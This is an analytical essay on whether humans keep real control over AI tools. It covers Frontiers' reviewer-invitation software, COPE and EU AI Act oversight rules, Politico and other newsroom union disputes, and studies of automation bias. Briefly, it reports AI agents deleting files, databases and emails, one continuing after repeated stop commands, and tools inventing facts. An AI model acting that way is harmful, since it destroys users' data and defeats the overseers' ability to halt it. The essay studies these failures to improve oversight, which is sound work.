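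A stop button does not guarantee either condition. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the light means, has no meaningful control. Conversely, a well-designed system might respond to the right reasons without anyone supervising it.

A system that picks reviewers should mainly track whether each person can judge the paper, but software that cancels an expert's invitation because the places are full is tracking the number of reviewers. Tracing also looks weak in Okun's case. He understood his responsibility but not the software's rules, and the office staff seem not to have known about the pause. Engineers elsewhere in the company presumably understood the rules, but it is unclear whether any felt answerable for a particular paper's review. Fenter told The Transmitter that a research integrity team oversees the automated quality checks at every stage,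 but he did not mention anyone who does the same for invitations.

This theory only partly supports the argument for a stop control. Frontiers could meet both conditions without giving Okun one, by improving its matching and having a trained staff member watch invitations and stop them when necessary. But that staff member would then have the real control, and printing only Okun's name would be misleading.

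### The Frontiers sequence, step by step

The table applies these ideas to each stage of the case. It relies on Okun's account of events and Fenter's statement that a pause was available. The last column gives the person who was publicly answerable for the manuscript then, or would have been if the journal had published it.

| Step | Who caused it | Who could have prevented it | Whose name stood on it |
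|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA invites other researchers before any of Okun's choices accept | Frontiers, which set the timing | Frontiers; Okun too, if he had known how to pause invitations or remove names | Okun |
| Two researchers whom Okun considers unqualified accept | AIRA's matching, and the two researchers | Frontiers, by matching better; the two researchers, by declining. Okun could probably have removed them afterwards | Okun |
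| The office tells Okun to ignore AIRA's invitations | Office staff | Office staff, by pausing the invitations or telling him how | Okun for the manuscript; nobody for the advice |
| One of Okun's experts accepts and AIRA revokes his other invitations | Frontiers, through whatever rule triggers this | Frontiers; possibly Okun, if a pause also blocks cancellations | Okun |
| The office says it cannot turn the assistant off | Office staff, or whoever trained them | Frontiers' managers | Okun for the manuscript; nobody for the refusal |
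| The paper is accepted or rejected | The handling editor; Okun had apparently left by then | The handling editor, or the chief editor for a rejection | Whoever took over, if anyone did |

Okun's name was on the manuscript through five steps, none of which he caused. He might have prevented two or three, but only with a control he says the office told him did not exist. The person responsible has proper control only at the last step, the decision to accept or reject, which Fenter stresses a human always makes.

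The table does not entirely clear Okun of blame, since the guidelines explain how to remove names from the invitation list and an editor has some duty to read them. But he asked the people whose job was to know, and they gave him a wrong or incomplete answer, so it would be harsh to expect much more from a volunteer.

### What COPE recommends

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) addressed automated decisions in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Decision Making* (2021). COPE says nobody should treat this discussion document as formal policy, so a publisher that ignores it has not broken a COPE rule.

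The document separates automation from AI. Automation follows fixed rules, as when a system reminds late authors to resubmit. AI learns from data to make predictions or choices. One of COPE's examples of AI is software, very similar to AIRA, that searches a large database of researchers, lists suitable reviewers and invites them. COPE adds that the two can combine, so that an AI result triggers an automatic action with no person involved.

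COPE says that an AI tool alone must not accept or reject a paper, and that an editor should be directly involved in the decision. Automation that moves a paper through peer review is acceptable, and in many cases expected, as long as it does not end in the AI making that decision. The document's acceptance of such automation supports Frontiers' position.

Other passages support Okun's position. AI systems should support people in making "informed choices in accordance with their role", and cancelling an editor's invitations does not seem to do that. Publishers should also provide guidance and technical support, clearly tell the affected editors, reviewers and authors about any AI-powered automation, and explain to them how the algorithm reached its result. By Fenter's own account, Frontiers failed to explain the pause to Okun.

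COPE holds the publisher ultimately accountable for editorial decisions, whether a person or an AI made them. That weakens the second step of the argument, since the editor is not the only one who answers for the review. But readers see the editor's name on the article and may know nothing about COPE.

The document also has no procedure for an editor who disagrees with an AI tool. It does set out how authors can challenge a decision that involved AI, and it raises the question of what should happen when a reviewer disagrees with a tool.

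COPE said in 2021 that it would update its recommendations regularly. The document was first published in April 2023, and the version history on its COPE page lists only the original version. There is no sign of a 2026 code that replaces it.

### A publisher that rules out AI decisions

John Benjamins, a Dutch publisher best known for linguistics, has a stricter policy. In its *AI Policy*, updated on 26 November 2026, the company says it does not use generative AI or any other AI-based tool to make publication decisions. It also bars reviewers from generating their reports with AI, explaining that it invites them for their expertise and knowledge of current research, which it does not think AI has.

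Editors at John Benjamins may use an AI tool if they consider it indispensable, but they must first discuss it with the publisher, make sure it is secure, and fully understand its limitations. They remain responsible for overseeing it. This fits the control condition well, because the editor who answers for the tool also chose it and can presumably stop using it. At Frontiers, by contrast, the publisher chose the tool, and Okun could not get it switched off.

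But a publisher could adopt the John Benjamins wording and still let software invite reviewers, because "decisions on publications" most naturally means accepting or rejecting them. Frontiers also says it leaves those decisions to people. To protect someone in Okun's position, a policy would have to specify which earlier decisions belong to the editor and bar software from reversing them.

### The university presses' charter

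A larger group of publishers made a looser promise in November 2026. Seven university presses, led by Cambridge and Bristol, launched the University Press Charter during University Press Week. The founders' announcement, reproduced by Lord (2026), in *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing*, lists six commitments:

- putting quality, integrity and trust at the heart of publishing
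- being more transparent about publishing services, value and choices
- developing responsible approaches to AI
- widening participation in creating and sharing knowledge
- supporting responsible research assessment
- working with the scholarly communities that the presses serve

The announcement also says that signatories will keep "human judgment at the center of AI". According to the charter's host, the Association of University Presses, the founders invite signatories to show what steps they have taken to keep human judgement at the centre of "their work" (AUPresses, 2026). This wording is broader and would more easily include choosing reviewers. Neither version specifies what human judgement requires when an editor and a tool disagree, or mentions a right to stop the tool.

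The charter has spread quickly. The founders counted 108 signatories in 26 countries, while AUPresses put the figure at 138 in 31. *Facing Uncertainty, University Press 'Charter' Calls for a Commitment to Scholarly Publishing* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the charter grew out of discussions between British and North American institutions over the summer, and that several British presses plan talks with funders, universities and policymakers.

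The charter is for university-based publishers, so it does not bind Frontiers, which is a commercial company. Mandy Hill, the managing director of Cambridge University Press, draws the same contrast and complains that some publishers, which she does not name, are "not prioritizing rigorous peer review". An editor at a signatory press could at least quote the charter in a complaint. But a promise this general would be hard to enforce, and neither announcement describes a penalty for breaking it.

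### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act writes something close to a stop control into law. It puts special duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines largely by what people use them for.

Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, spot malfunctions, and stay aware that they may be inclined to trust it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it safely. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some room to argue.

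Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and report the problem. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

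If these articles applied to AIRA, Frontiers would be both provider and deployer, because it built the software and uses it. An office that told an editor it could not turn the system off would then find that hard to defend. But the deployer chooses who oversees the system, so Frontiers could choose someone at head office. Okun could then insist that somebody be able to stop AIRA, but not necessarily that he be the one.

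### Whether choosing reviewers is high-risk

The articles probably don't apply to AIRA. Annex III of the Act lists the main high-risk uses, and the closest to AIRA's is what the European Commission's *AI Act* page calls "employment, management of workers and access to self-employment". The Commission's example is software that sorts CVs. The category also covers systems that allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits.

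Reviewer selection arguably belongs in the category, because AIRA picks people for a task and the Commission reads the category broadly. According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, it may cover self-employed people, professionals and contractors as well as employees. Providers can sometimes avoid the high-risk label by showing that a tool does only a narrow or preparatory task. But a specialist quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* warns that this exception does not apply to any Annex III system that profiles people, and matching researchers to papers by their record might count as profiling.

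The case against is stronger. Journal reviewers are typically unpaid and have no employment contract with the publisher, so they lose no income if the software doesn't select them. A researcher's publications are a record of expertise, which is quite different from behaviour or personal traits. The profiling rule matters only if the system already falls under one of the listed uses. The case against would be weaker for a journal that paid its reviewers.

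Article 14 aims to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. A weak review of a neuroscience paper could conceivably harm someone eventually, but the employment category concerns a different kind of danger.

The Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published in May 2026, are still relevant to Frontiers' defence that a human always makes the final decision, because they reject that defence for employment tools. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a person has the last word. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* adds that a "human in the loop" does not change the classification by itself. Human involvement counts only as evidence that the tool's task is narrow or preparatory, or improves work that a person has already finished.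 Suggesting reviewers to an editor seems to fit that description. Inviting them automatically fits it less well, and cancelling the editor's invitations does not fit it at all.

These duties are not yet in force, even for systems that are clearly high-risk. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year through the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, follow on 2 August 2028.

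The delay is partly due to late technical standards. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, so companies still have no agreed specification for adequate human oversight. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has mostly given itself more time.

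EU law does not currently require Frontiers to give its editors a way to stop the tool, and it may never do so. Editors who want one will have to get the publisher to commit to it, ideally in writing and before they agree to handle papers.

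## The case for staff agreement before a tool is used

An editor who asks a large publisher for a written promise has little to bargain with, because the publisher can usually find another editor. Union members have more leverage because they can ask together. Some American newsrooms now have contracts that require the employer to notify staff about a new AI tool and negotiate over it before putting it into use. Supporters want these contracts to settle in advance who controls a tool. If the employer breaks the contract, the union files the complaint, so reporters don't have to choose between objecting alone and keeping quiet.

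Much of the argument is about timing. Once a tool is in use, the employer has paid for it, customers may like it, and staff who object have to show that it does harm. Before launch, the employer still has to explain what the tool is for and who will check its output, and the tool is easier to change. Reporters may also notice problems that engineers miss, such as an archive full of outdated articles.

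Many newsroom workers seem to want this kind of say. Columbia Journalism Review's *In a volatile landscape for AI and labor rights* describes a study by Ananny and Karr of the trade press, union statements and collective agreements. They found workers who thought their leaders were keener on generative AI than the workers themselves were, and who had lost trust in decisions their bosses made with little openness. In their documents, the unions asked for a part in those decisions and in writing the ethics guidelines. Unions write such documents to persuade, so the documents are better evidence of what active members want than of what the whole staff thinks.

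The NewsGuild, the main American union for journalists, has 27,000 journalists as members (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). The union accepts AI for "assistance, not for original work creation" and wants journalists to have the final say over published work. Frontiers also promises its editors a final say, but the NewsGuild wants that right written into a contract that an outsider can enforce.

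### The employers' reply

Employers answer that they can't wait. Politico, the political news company, made this argument most fully in late 2025, after losing an arbitration over AI. Its chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and global editor-in-chief, John Harris, wrote to staff that "the media landscape is shifting as we speak, and we must adapt quickly." They named new products that were changing how people find news, and said that Google, Apple and Meta were competing directly for Politico's readers' attention.

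Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of Politico's owner, the German publisher Axel Springer, told staff in May 2025 that companies would either use AI extensively or disappear (Tani, 2025, *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*). He has also said that employees need to explain themselves only if they didn't use AI, according to MediaPost's *AI Fail*. The union holds nearly the opposite position, that management has to explain itself before it uses a tool.

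The NewsGuild's president, Jon Schleuss, doubts that speed is worth much here. *How the U.S.’s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught* (Tameez, 2026) quotes his advice to publishers, given to Fast Company, not to "lean into the very unpopular thing". But some customers do want AI products. Politico told Tani that its subscribers had requested a customisable summary of its content more than any other feature, and that they were "thrilled" with the early results.

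The employers have a stronger argument that a collective agreement often runs for three years, and AI tools change a great deal in that time. Definitions agreed at the start may fit badly by the end, and a union could use a vague clause to hold up a harmless tool. The duty to bargain in good faith under American labour law doesn't give the union a veto, though, because neither side has to make concessions.

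### What the Politico contract required

The PEN Guild, a NewsGuild unit, represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. Its members ratified their first contract in 2024. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes the contract's two main protections.

Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that substantially affect unit members' job duties or could lead to layoffs. In The A.V. Club's *Politico staff gear up for legal battle with management over AI*, unit chair Ariel Wittenberg describes the notice rule as covering any "new technology" that substantially affects those duties.

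The other clause covers AI that supplements or assists newsgathering, which under the contract includes collecting, organising and recording information. Any such use must comply with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight", according to the wording quoted by MediaPost.

Both clauses leave room for dispute. Management can argue that a tool barely affects anyone's duties, or that it doesn't gather news. It is also unclear whether a company would have to give new notice when it replaces the model inside an existing tool, which could change the output substantially. Neither clause lets an individual reporter stop a tool. A reporter who sees an error can complain to the union, but the tool keeps running while the union pursues the case.

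### Two tools and their errors

The first tool, Live Summaries, published running summaries on Politico's homepage during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and that autumn's vice-presidential debate. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook bars, and the tool attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union complained that Politico removed these errors without following its usual correction process.

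Politico launched the second tool, Report-Builder, in March 2025 through a partnership with Capitol AI. Subscribers to Politico Pro, an expensive service for lobbyists and other policy professionals, could ask it for a report on a topic. It would write about 500 words, with a headline and citations to reporters' articles, and no editor read the report before the subscriber did.

Staff found serious mistakes in Report-Builder's output and taped printouts of them to a wall in Politico's office. One report discussed the "potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", although the Supreme Court had overturned that abortion ruling in 2022 and Politico had broken the news that the court was preparing to do so. A staff member asked what the Basket Weavers Guild and the League of Left-Handed Plumbers were lobbying Congress about. Neither group exists, but Report-Builder generated an answer in which the weavers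 were concerned about data privacy and the plumbers about taxes on tips.

Few subscribers would ask a trick question like the one about the weavers, but a lobbyist might well ask about a small, real organisation that Politico had never covered. A tool that makes up positions for fictional groups would probably make them up for that organisation too. Politico described the product as a beta test and a work in progress, and its product team corrected some of the errors that staff reported, including the one about Roe.

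### Management's defence

Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, defended Report-Builder at the arbitration hearing on 11 July 2025. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) summarises his testimony from a transcript that Nieman Lab obtained. Schatz said he would not have published some of the tool's output as articles, because it "does not reflect reality". But he argued that the newsroom's standards didn't apply because the tool sat "outside the newsroom". Product and engineering staff had built it, and editorial staff didn't review what it wrote.

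Politico's leaders had also said that Report-Builder was closer to a search engine than to a journalist and replaced nobody's job. They argued that Live Summaries weren't newsgathering, according to TokenRing's *Landmark AI arbitration victory* (2025).

Some of this is reasonable. Newspapers don't hold their search tools to the same standards as their front pages, and a subscriber who reads a clear beta warning knows to check the results. MediaPost's commentator thought Schatz's distinction between a report and an article "sounds right".

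But a search engine shows the reader an article, while Report-Builder wrote new claims and attached them to reporters' work under Politico's brand. The argument about editorial review is also circular, because it would let a company avoid the contract's oversight requirement by failing to provide oversight. The contract required human oversight of certain AI tools, and Schatz cited the lack of human oversight as a reason the contract's standards didn't apply.

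### The ruling of 26 November 2025

The arbitrator ruled for the union on both tools. According to NewsGuild, he found that Politico had not given the union the required notice or a chance to bargain. Live Summaries had run in prime positions on the homepage without human editing and outside the normal publishing system. Report-Builder had produced "glaring errors" that would not have met newsroom standards. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* reports that he also called some of Report-Builder's material "erroneous and even absurd".

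MediaPost describes the oversight of Live Summaries a little differently, saying the tool was subject to editorial control but updated so fast that editors could barely keep up. The two descriptions may both be accurate if editors could fix a summary only after readers had seen it. The union and the arbitrator evidently did not consider that enough oversight.

In his best-known passage, the arbitrator wrote that AI clearly wins if the goal is speed and accuracy can be sacrificed, but that if accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". That wording limits his finding to the two products he was judging, which dated from 2024 and 2025 and ran without an editor. A newer model with an editor checking it might satisfy him.

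However, Politico would have broken the notice and bargaining clauses even if both tools had been flawless, so those clauses are likely to remain useful to unions as the software improves. Complaints about invented facts may get harder to win.

The NewsGuild called the Politico ruling an important precedent for the American news industry. The ruling may influence other cases, but it doesn't bind other employers, because arbitrators interpret one contract at a time. Sheikholeslami and Harris told staff that they respected the decision and would keep their commitments.

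### From grievance to remedy

After the ruling that Politico had broken the contract, the company and the union spent months negotiating a remedy. On 22 May 2026 the union announced in NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* that Politico would close Report-Builder and would not bring back Live Summaries.

| Date | Event | Months since the first grievances |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The PEN Guild files its first grievances | 0 |
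| March 2025 | Report-Builder goes live | about 7 |
| 11 July 2025 | The arbitration hearing takes place | about 11 |
| 26 November 2025 | The arbitrator rules for the union | about 15 |
| 22 May 2026 | The union announces that both tools will close | about 21 |

The union's announcement dates its grievances over the two products to August 2024, but Report-Builder launched seven months later, so the earliest grievance was probably about the convention summaries. Tani reports that the union filed a complaint in early 2025, which may have been the one about Report-Builder.

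It took twenty-one months to stop software that Politico could have paused in a day. Report-Builder launched while the first dispute was still open, and Politico apparently kept it available for nearly six months after the ruling. The contract did not help any reader who relied on a bad report in the meantime.

The dates also weaken the employers' argument about speed. Semafor reported in 2024 that Politico was developing Report-Builder. If management had given notice by the end of that year, the 60-day notice period would have ended around the start of March 2025, the month the tool launched. Political parties also announce their conventions far in advance. Notice would probably not have delayed Politico at all. Bargaining might have caused some delay, but hardly as much as a dispute that ended with the loss of both products.

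The remedy is also limited to those products. In November 2026 Politico began testing a connection that lets some subscribers use its energy reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor & Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. A subscriber could presumably get much the same report from one of those assistants as Report-Builder used to write. Whether Politico owes the union notice of such a product depends on how much the product affects journalists' duties, which the two sides also disputed last time.

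### The byline protest in Ohio

Journalists with the right to withhold their bylines may have a quicker option than waiting 21 months. On 28 October 2026, union members at the *Akron Beacon Journal* and the *Record-Courier*, two Ohio papers owned by USA Today Co., began withholding their bylines to protest against DeeperDive, a chatbot that summarises the papers' coverage on their websites. They planned to do this for 14 days, including the midterm elections, on stories that featured the chatbot.

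Tawney Beans, chair of the Akron unit, said in NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026), "We have the right to withhold our bylines for reasons of journalistic integrity." Union contracts commonly grant this right. The tactic is older than these AI tools. Poynter (2021) reported that journalists at another Ohio paper, the *Toledo Blade*, withheld their names to protest how managers had edited stories about the attack on the US Capitol. In both disputes, reporters didn't want readers to hold them responsible for words that managers or an AI tool had changed or added.

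The Ohio union alleges that DeeperDive has made up facts and broken editorial standards in many cases across the company's papers. In the worst example it gives, from October, the chatbot replaced a murder suspect's name with that of the reporter covering the case. The union also says the tool violates the company's own rule against publishing computer-generated content without a human "in the loop".

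These allegations come only from the union, but the last one is plausible. If DeeperDive answers readers directly, as chatbots usually do, no editor can check each answer first. The company would then have to change either the rule or the tool.

The journalists wanted their names removed from the affected stories and asked for DeeperDive to be paused until the company followed its policies. NewsGuild's *Our communities want news, not AI slop!*, a petition to readers, also asks for the pause. USA Today Co. does not appear to have answered the protest publicly, and no outcome had emerged by early December 2026. The software can keep running without the reporters' names, as at the *Sacramento Bee*.

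### McClatchy, the Seattle Times and Reuters

McClatchy unions filed grievances in the spring over the company's rewriting tool, seeking the advance notice that their contracts promised. The clearest gain so far is at the *Bee*, where reporters can keep their names off the rewritten stories. No ruling on the notice clauses appears to be public.

Since then, McClatchy has cut many of the jobs. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the *Idaho Statesman*, one of the papers whose union had filed a grievance, lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors in September. The company's four papers in Washington State lost seven positions, including that of the reporter who covered Tacoma's city hall and schools. Michael Lycklama, who chairs the Idaho union, said management had presented "no kind of plan or roadmap" for the future.

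McClatchy's executives said they remained "deeply committed to local journalism" and would invest in reporting that is hard to replicate. In November they told employees that the local journalism that had long sustained the company was no longer a viable business, according to Editor & Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. The layoffs may have had more to do with falling revenue than with AI. Either way, a right to advance notice of a new tool is much less useful to a reporter who has been laid off.

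Some unions have therefore asked for job guarantees. In 2024 the union at Mashable, Lifehacker and PC Mag negotiated a tentative contract that barred their owner, Ziff Davis, from laying off members or cutting their base pay because of generative AI, Nieman Lab reported. Such a clause goes further than requiring notice, but it may be hard to enforce, because an employer that is losing money can nearly always give another reason for a layoff.

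Union members at the *Seattle Times* picketed on 30 September 2026 for a guarantee that AI would not replace any newsroom jobs. The company had already agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, but the union said this left copy editors and photographers unprotected, according to *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026). A ban on AI-written stories protects writers, but it still lets an employer use software for the grammar checks that a copy editor does.

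Reuters journalists pressed harder, authorising a strike over wages and AI protections in November 2026 that would have been their first open-ended stoppage since 1980 (Culpepper, 2026, *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*). On 7 December, after a year of negotiations, the union and the company reached a tentative agreement. It offers a 12 percent raise over three years, new AI "guardrails" and protections for workers on visas, according to Editor & Publisher's *Reuters union averts strike with tentative contract touting 12% wage lift*. Members were due to vote the next day. The union's announcement listed the AI terms alongside pay, but it is hard to judge how strong they are without the exact wording. If they only promise to consult staff, they would be much weaker than Politico's notice clause.

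### What an arbitrator can order

In August 2026, an arbitrator ordered the *Washington Post* to reinstate Karen Attiah, with back pay. The paper had fired Attiah, an opinion writer, the year before over social media posts. According to OPB's *Washington Post ordered to reinstate Black opinion writer fired after Charlie Kirk* (2026), the *Post* had failed to prove gross misconduct, and so lacked the "good and sufficient cause" that its union contract requires. The case did not involve AI, but the same kind of clause could protect a journalist fired for objecting to an AI tool.

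However, the arbitrator's power comes from the contract. If the contract doesn't mention AI or new technology, the arbitrator may have nothing to enforce, and normally can't add a rule just because it would be fairer.

Most journalists don't have a contract like Politico's, and getting one is slow. The PEN Guild formed in 2021 and didn't ratify its first agreement until 2024. Staff with real authority over others usually fall outside American bargaining units, so the editors best placed to supervise an AI tool may have no union to back them. A reporter in a newsroom without a union has only the employer's policy and any statutory protection for whistleblowers.

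### Authors and academic editors

Book authors generally sign contracts with their publishers individually. As independent contractors, they don't have the legal right to bargain as a group that American employees have. An author with a good agent could ask for the right to approve any AI-generated marketing copy, but it would cover only that author's books, and a first-time novelist would have little chance of getting it.

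Even successful authors seem reluctant to object openly. Several bestselling writers complained to Wired about their publishers' AI tools in October 2026 but stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, according to The A.V. Club's *How AI tools are souring relationships between publishers and authors*. One said the marketing copy for a novel contained made-up quotations from the book, and that the publisher "gaslit" the author who pointed this out. Others suspected that AI was behind suggested revisions that made little sense. Some were considering other ways to publish, which Hirschman would call exit.

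The complaints are hard to check because the authors and most of the books are unnamed. Macmillan, one of the publishers whose employees also spoke to Wired, said its leaders had issued no directive to use Google's Gemini "for any part of the publishing process", but staff could still have chosen to use it. An author who suspects that a publisher used AI to edit a book has no obvious way to find out. A notice clause would have required the publisher to tell the author.

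Unpaid academic editors like Okun also lack a union, and they are scattered across universities in many countries. An editorial board could still ask its publisher for 60 days' notice before any change to how the software invites reviewers. The board's leverage would be its members' threat to resign together. Without a binding contract, it could not appeal to an arbitrator if the publisher broke its word.

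Two months' notice that editors could no longer turn the software off would have let Okun and his colleagues object together before any of them had a manuscript at stake. He could also have declined the paper instead of refusing halfway through to lend his name to the process.

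## Whether the final say gives people real control

Frontiers defends its software by pointing out that a human editor always accepts or rejects the paper, and the NewsGuild wants journalists to have the final say over what their newsrooms publish. Both positions assume that whoever formally decides also controls the outcome. For that to be true, four conditions have to hold:

- The person can see what the tool did.
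- They have time to judge it before it takes effect.
- They can reverse it.
- The reversal holds, so the tool does not undo it or repeat the mistake.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported failures of AI agents, a term it uses for anything from chatbots to programs that run code and manage files. In 38 cases, users could not tell what the agent was doing. In 60, the problem was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it, and in 54 of those the agent was working largely on its own. Attempts to stop the agent or bring in a person failed in 42 cases, and people had no effective way to repair the damage in 42 cases. One incident can count in several groups. The incidents come from public databases, so the counts don't show how often agents fail in practice.

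The table sets some of these incidents beside the complaints about Frontiers.

| Condition | An incident where it failed | The nearest equivalent at Frontiers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | A user asked an agent to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing, until about 15 years of family photos had gone | The guidelines' passages on invitations mention no warning before the software cancels one |
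| Time | A coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds | Okun's expert lost an invitation within hours |
| Reversing | An agent wiped a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin | Okun could invite the expert again, but the expert might not answer |
| Holding | A false Copilot answer about a German journalist disappeared for three days and then came back | Sakata decided to reject a paper, and the system invited another reviewer |

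A stop control can also fail. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent delete her emails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and shut it down. Wang and colleagues argue that people's control depends less on how good the model is than on how the organisation sets it up. Frontiers could install a much better matching model and still leave editors unable to keep an invitation open.

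### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Someone who meets all four conditions may still use their control badly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output too readily and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. People may overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it, or follow advice they had reason to doubt.

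Algorithm aversion, the opposite fault, is rejecting a tool's output too readily. It often starts when people see the tool make a mistake, and it can last even when the tool's record is better than their own. An editor who has just seen AIRA invite two unsuitable reviewers might then reject its good suggestions too. The same group can show both faults. Doctors in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) trusted some wrong answers from an AI and distrusted some correct ones.

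People tend to be less averse to a tool when they can change its output even slightly, according to 2018 research cited in *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026). They will even knowingly give up some accuracy for some control, as De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. A publisher that wants editors to use its software therefore has its own reason to offer a pause button. But the fact that editors want control is not evidence that it improves decisions.

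### How often people catch an AI's mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed its tests on two, and contained a defect that the tests did not catch on the other two. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and they moved on only when they were satisfied. They knew that the tests covered only the basics.

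Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of that extra effort went into rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

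A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though only six people were in that group.

Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan, in which Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors worked on six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT advice, which was error-free for one group and contained deliberate errors on three cases for the other. Accuracy averaged 84.9 percent with the error-free advice and 73.3 percent with the flawed advice. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician.

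A follow-up trial tested the effect of giving doctors better information. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw ChatGPT's advice on six cases, half of it wrong. Some also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on three other AI models. They scored significantly higher than the doctors who saw only the advice. For Frontiers, the equivalent might be a warning beside any suggested reviewer whose publications barely match the paper.

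Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but even experienced people miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

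These studies mostly count missed errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) also counted good suggestions that people rejected. They asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. People caught 82 percent of mistyped numbers but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. One figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know those rules, and just 21 percent of people accepted it.

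Some participants also had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also overruled fewer correct answers. An editor who has to email the office about each unwanted invitation will probably object less often too, whether or not the objections are sound.

Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias among people like Okun. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that matched their work, and the studies among the nine that did the same found much weaker effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 percent. But they corrected a mistaken one after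 right advice in only 29, so they still lost slightly more correct judgements than they gained.

### Call screeners who saw the wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives its child-welfare hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, and the staff decide which families to investigate. After the tool launched in 2016, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to test whether staff followed the wrong scores.

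The system labelled the highest-risk calls "mandatory" investigations, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. Staff investigated 66 percent of all calls with that label, compared with 57 percent of those labelled by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest.

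The staff had heard the allegations and could look up the family's records, so they did not depend on the score. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. This evidence comes from real work with serious consequences, though not from a randomised trial. Staff still investigated most of the wrongly labelled calls.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) thought such successes were exceptional. Green examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and found that most of the research contradicts them. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, usually with worse results. Green also warned that a nominal human role creates a false sense of security and makes it easier for vendors and officials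 to escape responsibility.

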